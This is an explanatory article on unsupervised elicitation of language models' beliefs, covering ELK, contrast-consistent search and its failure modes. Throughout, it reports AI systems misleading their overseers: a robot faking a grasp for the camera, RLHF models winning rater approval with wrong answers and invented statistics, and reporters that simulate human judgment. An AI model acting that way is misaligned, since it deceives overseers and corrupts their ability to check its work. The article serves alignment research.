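# Eliciting a language model's beliefs without human labels

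## Why human labels can fail, and what a model may know anyway

A language model is a program that learns a great deal about the world by learning to predict text. To draw out that knowledge, developers usually have people mark the model's answers as true or false, or pick the better of two, and then train the model towards the answers people prefer. Each of these judgements is a label, and the person or organisation whose judgements train or check the model is its overseer. Since about 2022, researchers have also tried to draw out what a model takes to be true without human labels on the training examples. These label-free methods, also called unsupervised elicitation, are meant for questions on which the overseer's judgement is unreliable.

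Human labels can reward behavior that only looks correct. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an example from work with DeepMind, in which researchers trained simulated robots by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluator approved, and training reinforced the trick. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so the evaluator could judge depth. This fix depended on someone noticing the trick and on a better view being easy to provide.

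### How labels steer a model

A pretrained model, or base model, has learned only to continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may answer or add another quiz question, because its training text contains both patterns. Developers then train it further on human judgements. In imitation training, people write good answers and the model learns to produce similar text. In approval training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a "reward model" that predicts those marks, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. The robots of 2017 were trained the same way, and one of them learned a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

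Training a model to imitate human text or to earn human approval does not directly reward truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes how both methods can produce false answers. People write down their misconceptions, so a model that imitates people will repeat them. Approval training rewards a false answer whenever the rater cannot see that it is false. Burns and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, and they expect that larger models alone will not fix it.

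Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the damage from approval training by comparing raters' verdicts with golden labels, which a benchmark treats as correct. For questions about a long story, the golden labels came from several readers with no time limit, while the raters had three minutes. After RLHF with a general-purpose reward model, the raters approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but their correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the raters accepted 70.2% of its answers after training, up from 46.7% before. In one case, the model chose the wrong answer to a question about open-access publishing and supported it with invented statistics, which the rater cited as the reason for agreeing.

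Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind those figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found two problems. The reward model had judged each argument without seeing the story. The language model had seen the story, but cut so short that in 86 to 88% of examples it no longer contained enough information to settle the question. When they repaired one of the three experimental settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over the course of training. With the newer model and the old cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The repaired experiment suggests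 that the outcome depends heavily on whether the judge, human or machine, can check the answer.

Even experts often fail to catch errors. In the experiment behind *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors planted in some of the assessments. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible.

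Most checkers can no longer keep up with the work that needs checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) contrast this volume with the limited supply of human attention. Software can verify the steps of a formal proof, but El Louadi (2026) points out in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that scarce experts must still judge whether the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question.

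### The camera and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard description of the problem. In its example, an AI system controls the machinery of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would then record. People rate these predicted videos, a model learns to predict the ratings, and the system carries out whichever actions lead to a video that people would like.

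When the actions are simple, people can follow everything that happens. But the system also searches through sequences too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, in which case the predicted video would still look excellent.

However, if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has tampered with it, its internal computation must include the tampering in some form. The fact the overseer needs is latent, meaning that it is inside the model but the overseer can't see it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report such facts.

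An obvious first step is to give the predictor a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on situations where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in situations people don't understand. But this training could produce either of two quite different reporters.

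The direct translator works from the predictor's own representation of the room. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond and converts its position into human terms, such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

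To see why we cannot use labels to tell the two apart, let $z(x)$ be what the predictor's internal picture implies about the diamond in situation $x$, and let $h(x)$ be what a person would conclude.

1. People supply the labels, so the label for situation $x$ is $h(x)$.
2. The direct translator answers $z(x)$ and the human simulator answers $h(x)$.
3. Developers train only on situations that people fully understand. If the people and the predictor are both right about these, then $h(x) = z(x)$ in every one.
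4. Both reporters therefore match every label. Training works by reducing a measure of error, the loss, and here the two have the same loss.
5. Their answers part only where $h(x) \neq z(x)$, which includes every case where tampering fools people. Nobody can supply a reliable label there.

For the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the cases look like this:

| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
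|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the labeller predictably misses it | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |
| A perfect fake replaces it | No reliable label | No | Yes |

The labeller's mistake in the third row makes things worse, because the simulator reproduces it and scores full marks, while the translator gives the correct answer and loses marks.

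Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of collecting better data. A person could operate the vault, try to trick the other people watching, and then label the result from inside knowledge. This would catch a reporter that copies an onlooker, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. Such a reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but finding an explanation that people can follow may take much more computing power than training the predictor did.

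Christiano and colleagues' argument concerns the worst case: they reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible scenario that defeats it. The argument establishes that the labels do not determine whether training produces an honest reporter or a human simulator. They left open which one training would produce, though they thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter would generalise honestly. Whether real models become human simulators is an empirical question.

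Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a formal version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every training label is correct, "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" perform equally well in training, because they give different answers only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, any AI that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training strategy that does not favor one equally capable system over another could still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator.

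The proof also needs a distinction between truthful and honest answers. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the AI itself considers it the most probable answer, so an AI with false beliefs can be honest and wrong. They assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which may not hold for a very alien model. Their impossibility result concerns training on feedback about behaviour, so it does not rule out methods based on the model's internals.

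### Reading a model from the inside

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each word. A researcher can record the activations at the end of "Cats are mammals" and at the end of "Cats are reptiles", then compare them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on such a list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

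$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the activations on text $x$, $\theta$ for the weights, $b$ for a constant, and $\sigma$ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it a text's activations lie. A researcher with labels can choose the weights so that the probe outputs a number near 1 for "Cats are mammals" and near 0 for "Cats are reptiles".

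The simpler method is to ask the model. Zero-shot prompting gives the model a question with no worked examples. For "Is 22+59=237?", the researcher checks whether the model gives "Yes" or "No" the higher probability. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved sums before the question. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that match the golden labels, and guessing on an evenly balanced yes-no test gives about 50%.

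Worked examples can also mislead a model if their answers are wrong. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, although accuracy stayed about the same for most of the models they tested. A model's output depends on what text it predicts will come next, and after several wrong answers it may predict another.

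Several results suggest that a model's activations contain information that is missing from its answers. Burns and colleagues tested five models on ten datasets and measured an average zero-shot accuracy of 67.2%, after correcting for the models' bias towards one answer or the other. A probe trained on the activations with ground-truth labels reached 83.7%. Part of that gap may arise because the labels teach the probe what the task is.

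Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, had three small open models generate 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. With two correct wordings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs, and ordering five of them correctly gives a score of 5/6. A linear probe, trained on a separate set of questions, beat every method that used only the model's output probabilities. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

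Wen and colleagues had less success with probes, which did little better than chance at detecting incorrect programs from a model trained with RLHF. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts, so in some of those cases the model may not have known that its program was wrong.

All of these probes learned from labels, so the same difficulty can arise. If the labels come from people, a direction in the activations that tracks what a person would believe fits the labels just as well as one that tracks the truth.

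Burns and colleagues therefore proposed using structure inside the model instead of labels. A model's representation of truth should satisfy rules that few of its other features satisfy; for instance, a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies this rule. Internal coherence maximization, which followed in 2025, has the model search for a set of labels that predict one another. Researchers still use golden labels to score both methods, so they can measure success only on questions whose answers someone already knows.

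## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth through negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues presented in 2022 as a proof of concept, finds a linear probe without using labels. The probe uses a language model's activations to estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-no question is "Yes". CCS works from a list of questions without answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It can only succeed if the activations already separate true statements from false ones well enough that a probe trained with labels would be accurate.

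### From question to probe

A researcher first writes out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. The answers can be any two that exclude each other, so the pair for a film review might end in "positive" and "negative". For news articles, Burns and colleagues paired the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one. They needed the dataset's labels to build these pairs, but they didn't give the labels to the probe.

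For question $i$, let $x_i^+$ be the text ending in "Yes" and $x_i^-$ the text ending in "No". The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations at the last word of each, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

These two lists of numbers differ partly because one text is true and the other false. They also differ because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect the final word to account for most of the difference. To remove its effect, the researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts, averages those of all the "No" texts, and subtracts from each text the average of its own group:

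$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

A toy example shows why this subtraction is necessary. Suppose a text's activations were two numbers. The first is 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No". The second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. A probe that uses only the first number can give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. These outputs obey the rule about negation, but they amount to answering "Yes" to every question. If "Yes" is correct half the time, the average "Yes" text is (5, 0) and the average "No" text is (−5, 0). Subtracting each group's average makes the first number 0 for every text, so only the second still varies.

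The subtraction works only if the correct answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". If "Yes" were correct every time, the two averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would remove the information about truth along with the information about the final word. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to prevent this. Canavan and colleagues point out that someone without labels can't check the balance.

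The probe has the form described earlier, now applied to the adjusted activations:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

Write $p^+$ for the probability it gives to the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the probability it gives to the "No" text. If these are the probabilities that two contradictory statements are true, they should add up to 1. The consistency loss measures how far they are from doing so:

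$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2$$

On its own, this loss has a useless solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text is perfectly consistent and contains no information. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The confidence loss also has a useless solution, in which the probe gives probability 0 to every text. The consistency loss rules this out because 0 and 0 do not add up to 1. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over all the contrast pairs. This average is zero only when one text in each pair gets probability 1 and the other 0.

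In practice $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ are two slightly different estimates of the same thing, the probability that the answer is "Yes". The final prediction is their average:

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right)$$

If the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2, the consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the prediction is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$. Other pairs of outputs compare as follows:

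| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Prediction for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A probe that gives the same output for every text can get a loss no lower than 0.20, as in the row with 0.4 twice. A probe with a higher average loss therefore does worse by this measure than one that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4.

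Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss. Because different starting points can lead to different probes, Burns and colleagues repeated the training ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, a choice that also needs no labels.

The confidence loss was meant to keep the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, but it also contributes to accuracy in other ways. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss at a time, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss still did poorly on its own when they changed the training so that the probe could no longer output 0.5 for everything.

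Their explanation is that a probe can only produce confident outputs if the activations vary a lot along its direction. The confidence loss therefore favours directions of high variation, and in a set of contrast pairs the difference between the two answers is often one of these. Without this loss, the probe can satisfy the consistency loss with a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

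### Which side is true?

The first and last rows of the table have the same loss. A probe that gives 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? No" satisfies the negation rule just as well as a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2. If training succeeds, it sorts the texts into a true group and a false group, but it doesn't determine which group is the true one.

The tie is not quite exact for an actual probe. Reversing the sign of its weights and constant turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8, and the total loss drops from 0.05 to 0.02, because the confidence loss depends only on the lower of the two probabilities. This small difference is unrelated to truth, and it vanishes as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Schouten and Bloem used a symmetric version of the confidence loss that removes it.

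Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which way round to read the probe's predictions. They scored the predictions both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that got 30% of the answers right was credited with 70%. A CCS score could therefore never fall below 50%, while a zero-shot prompting score could. On a test set of 400 questions, tossing a coin for each answer would score about 52% on average under this rule. The gain can be much larger for a probe that tracks something loosely related to the answers. If it scores 35% on one dataset and 65% on another, its actual average is 50%, but under the rule it averages 65%.

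A reviewer later criticized the paper for mentioning this choice in only one sentence. The review was posted under Burns's December 2022 companion essay on where the work fits in a wider plan for alignment. Relying on other people's reruns, the reviewer wrote that a fairer baseline significantly lowers the headline numbers but that the results generally hold up.

Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "Cats are reptiles" in group B. If the grouping is right, one of the two sentences is false, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must also be false. The researcher runs this compound sentence through the model and the probe, and whichever group it lands in is the false one. With "or" in place of "and", the sentence must be true and should land in the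 other group. Negation alone can't identify the false group because it only swaps true and false, whereas joining a true sentence to a false one with "and" always produces a false sentence.

The proposal appears only in an appendix, and the reported scores do not use it. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. This method requires the probe to stay accurate on compound sentences, which is uncertain. In about 500 evaluations for *ccs on compound sentences*, probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to generalize to compound ones in Llama 2 70B, but showed some transfer in Llama 3 70B.

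Later researchers have often used labels for this step. Canavan and colleagues chose the side that gave the higher AUROC, a score for how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting language models' fabrications, includes CCS and uses training labels to orient the probe, so the test labels don't affect the choice. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that avoids the ambiguity with Platt scaling, which rescales the probe's output and is normally fitted to labelled examples.

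CCS is trained without labels, but the accuracies from 2022 are not quite those of a label-free system, because choosing between the two sides takes one bit of supervision. If the probe is accurate, a handful of questions with well-known answers would supply that bit.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models released between 2019 and 2021, all far weaker than today's. GPT-J continues text from left to right, as most current language models do. RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned by filling in missing words. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

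The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one sentence follows from another, the endings of short stories, questions about a passage, and physical common sense. Most had 1,000 examples, with 60% used to train the probe without labels and 40% to test it. Because a model's accuracy can depend on the wording of a question, each dataset came with about nine different prompts.

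The researchers compared CCS with two other methods. The weaker was calibrated zero-shot prompting. They asked the model directly, then shifted the decision threshold until half of its answers fell on each side. This correction suits balanced datasets, and it raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The stronger method was a probe trained on the same activations with the correct labels.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
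|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, which inflates its zero-shot score.

On average, CCS beat zero-shot prompting by 4 points, about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the probe trained on labels. Most of that came from T5, which gained 12.7 points, while the other four models gained a little under 2 on average. An advantage that small is hard to separate from the benefit of choosing the better side on the test set, especially for GPT-J, whose scores are close to chance. The T5 result is more convincing because the model's own answers were only slightly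 better than guessing, yet CCS used its activations to answer more than 70% of the questions correctly, without any correct answers being given in training.

CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the question. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting. It needed little training data and sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, though this varied widely between datasets. Two simpler clustering methods in the same paper came within about a point of its average accuracy.

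Burns recalls in his essay that before 2022 he was unsure whether anyone could classify statements from unlabelled activations better than chance. He thought the main contribution was showing that unsupervised methods were a realistic option.

### When the model's answers go wrong

Burns and colleagues' main purpose was to develop a method that would still find the truth when a model's output was false, rather than to beat zero-shot prompting. They tried to create such a case by putting a misleading prefix before each question. The prefix was a series of questions with absurd answers. According to these answers, human life expectancy was 10 years, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, and the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon.

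This lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. At first sight, this fits the theory of latent knowledge, which predicts that the model's answers get worse while the information inside it stays intact.

The paper itself contains reasons for caution. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. The falsehoods may therefore have mattered little, and the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA because it was unlike the model's usual input. An appendix lists the words to which UnifiedQA assigned the highest probability after a film review. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" came first. With it, both became less likely and many of the top candidates were numbers, apparently because several answers in the prefix were numbers. Burns and colleagues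 take this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. But imitating the kind of answer in the prefix is different from giving a wrong answer while representing the right one.

The effect was also confined to one model. Across all five, the prefix lowered average zero-shot accuracy only from 67.2% to 65.4%, and GPT-J's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%. The CCS average stayed at 71.2%.

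The accuracy of CCS also depends on which part of the model the activations come from. The 83.8% came from UnifiedQA's encoder. When Burns and colleagues used the decoder, which is closer to the output, the prefix cut the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for zero-shot prompting. They concluded that the earlier layers are more robust and less tied to the model's upcoming output. In a model without a separate encoder, such as GPT-J, a researcher would have to find a suitable layer, which is harder without labels.

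Another experiment made the model's outputs uninformative instead of wrong. DeBERTa learned to predict hidden words, so its output means little when no word is hidden. Burns and colleagues gave Amazon reviews with nothing hidden to a version of DeBERTa that had no further training. They put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text, far from where they recorded the activations. Zero-shot prompting, adapted to this setting, reached 71.6% accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7%, about the same as in the standard setup. This is good evidence that CCS does not merely copy the model's output. However, classifying review sentiment is among the easiest of the ten tasks, and nothing in the setup pushed the model toward false outputs.

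In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) provided a cleaner test by training models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly whenever "Alice" did. A researcher can train a probe on Alice's easy questions and check whether it still finds the right answers to Bob's harder ones. A team led by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used 12 such tasks to test a family of methods that grew out of the CCS paper. The team had hoped to make CCS more robust but called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The variants differed little, and giving weight to the rule about negation made the average result across all layers worse.

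### One direction for many tasks

A probe could score well on a dataset for reasons specific to that dataset. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other, including cases where the answers changed from "positive" and "negative" to "Yes" and "No". On most datasets, accuracy was close to that of a probe trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, 0.6 points more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The researchers suspected that the activations for right and wrong answers differ especially clearly on easy tasks, which would make the direction easier to find.

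These results suggest that the models represent something common to many tasks and related to the correct answer, and that CCS does not pick up a separate quirk of each dataset. The researchers did use some data from each target dataset to compute new averages and subtract them, but this needs only unlabelled examples.

CCS has been less dependable in later work. Schouten and Bloem ran it on Llama-2-7b with 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. On simple statements, such as which country a city is in, it reached 99% accuracy almost every time. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting point. On two other datasets it averaged below 60%. EleutherAI likewise found that results varied so much between runs, datasets and models that finding a good probe might take many attempts. Bashkansky and colleagues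 investigated why CCS performs poorly on models that generate text from left to right, a weakness that Burns's essay had already acknowledged. Most current language models work this way, so the best results from 2022, which came from encoders, are a poor guide to how CCS would perform on them.

Burns and colleagues also said the method works only if the model can evaluate whether a statement is true and does so while processing it, because a probe can't recover an evaluation that the model never computed. They did not test any actively deceptive models. All their questions had clear-cut answers that people already knew, which made scoring possible, but they did not try the method on questions beyond human knowledge, which is its intended use.

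Burns said in his essay that the paper did not show how to distinguish what a model takes to be true from what a person would say. He guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only what a person would say. This is the human simulator problem again. The probabilities of "a person would say that cats are mammals" and "a person would say that cats are not mammals" also add up to about 1, so a direction that tracks human opinion can satisfy both losses.

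Burns hoped that more unlabelled structure could solve this. He expected a future model to contain only a few features that behave like truth, and he thought a version of CCS could list them all. He described an idea from the researcher Beth Barnes for choosing among them. On a question that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should give a probability near 0.5, while a feature for the model's own view should give a confident answer. He offered this as a rough sketch, and it depends on the list being short. A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition that CCS relies on.

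## Why consistency does not single out truth

The two CCS losses compare only the "Yes" and "No" texts of a single question, so they don't constrain how the answers to different questions relate. A probe can therefore sort questions by any property, as long as it gives the two texts of each pair opposite probabilities. Burns and colleagues had instead expected few features of a model besides truth to be consistent under negation.

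### Any property will do

Farquhar and colleagues proved this in two theorems. For the first, let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. It need not have anything to do with the answer. Define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its prediction for each question is $h(q)$. The proof consists of putting the probe into the formulas:

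$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h + (1 - (1 - h))\right) = h$$

The confidence loss is zero because $h$ is either 0 or 1, so one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0.

Take four questions, and let $h$ be 1 if the question mentions Paris and 0 if it doesn't:

| Question | Correct answer | $h$ | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Total loss | Probe's answer |
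|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This probe gets two of the four questions right, the average for random guessing, and its loss is zero. A probe that got all four right would also have a loss of zero. There are 16 ways to assign "Yes" or "No" to four questions. Each has a probe with zero loss, but only one gives the correct answer to every question. Most of the 2022 datasets have 600 training questions, which can be assigned answers in $2^{600}$ ways.

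The second theorem covers probes whose probabilities lie between 0 and 1, as those of real probes do. Start with any probe $p$ and choose any set of answers $g$. On every question where the probe's answer differs from $g$, replace both of its probabilities by one minus their value:

$$p'(x) = \begin{cases} p(x) & \text{if the probe's answer to } q \text{ is } g(q) \\ 1 - p(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

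The new probe gives the answers in $g$, and its loss is the same as before. If the original probe gave 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No", the new one gives 0.1 and 0.8. The two probabilities summed to 1.1 before and sum to 0.9 now, so they are still 0.1 away from 1. The theorem uses the symmetric version of the confidence loss, which depends on how close either probability comes to 0 or 1, and the smallest distance is 0.1 for both probes. So for every accurate probe there is another with the same loss that is right half the time.

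Both theorems are about which functions from texts to probabilities are possible. Farquhar and colleagues say that the theorems don't show that a linear probe could compute such a function from a given model's activations, or that training would find it. If nothing in the activations distinguished questions about Paris from the rest, no linear probe could sort new questions by that property. A probe has more freedom on the training questions because, as Schouten and Bloem point out, there are often fewer examples than numbers in each list of activations.

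Many probes achieve low loss, and the inductive biases of training determine which one it finds. These biases are everything apart from the loss that favours one solution over another, including the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the optimisation algorithm. They may well favour truth, but then the case for CCS rests on an empirical claim about models and datasets rather than on the logic of negation.

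### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested that empirical claim by adding distractions to the data. They used T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a larger Google DeepMind model that generates text from left to right. Besides CCS, they ran two standard methods on the difference between the two activations of each contrast pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into two clusters. They used a probe trained on labels and an untrained probe with random weights as upper and lower reference points for accuracy. They ran every method from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, not only those from the run with the lowest loss.

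In the simplest experiment, each text was a film review from the IMDb dataset followed by a sentence calling it "positive" or "negative". The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half. In Chinchilla, this reduced the accuracy of all the label-free methods on sentiment to about 50%. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The CCS probes split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained information about sentiment.

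Both texts of a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts of a "Banana" pair a probability near 1. This would break the negation rule and make the consistency loss high. The rule does allow the kind of probe in the first theorem. If the pair ends in "Banana", that probe gives the "positive" text a probability near 1 and the "negative" text one near 0, and if the pair ends in "Shed", it does the opposite. Its output depends on the combination of "positive" or "negative" with the added word, and a linear probe can use that combination only if the model has a direction for it.

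Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain the result in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* by assuming that models have such directions, for which there is some earlier evidence. For example, one number in the activations might be 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Half of the "positive" texts then have a 1 and half have a −1, so their average is 0. Subtracting the average was supposed to remove the effect of the answer word, but it leaves this number unchanged. The number always has opposite signs in the two texts of a pair, so it fits the negation rule perfectly.

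Real datasets contain people's opinions, unlike the random "Banana" and "Shed" endings, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it gave her randomly chosen opinion of whether the review was positive or negative. The text ended with a question about what the model thought, followed by one of the two answers. In Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, and the problem appeared in every layer of Chinchilla that the researchers examined. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, and they had to state the opinion several times in different words to get a clear effect.

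Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote that the probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. A feature that registers whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word in the final answer would produce the same results without modeling anyone's beliefs.

In another version of the experiment, Alice's opinion had to be inferred from worked examples. The task was to choose the topic of a text from the DBpedia dataset. In the examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

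This result is the closest of the three to the human simulator, but it is also the weakest. It did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, and Laurito and colleagues failed to reproduce it on three other models. The design is also ambiguous because each test text ended with a statement of which choice Alice says, so a probe whose output matched Alice's choice was arguably classifying that statement correctly.

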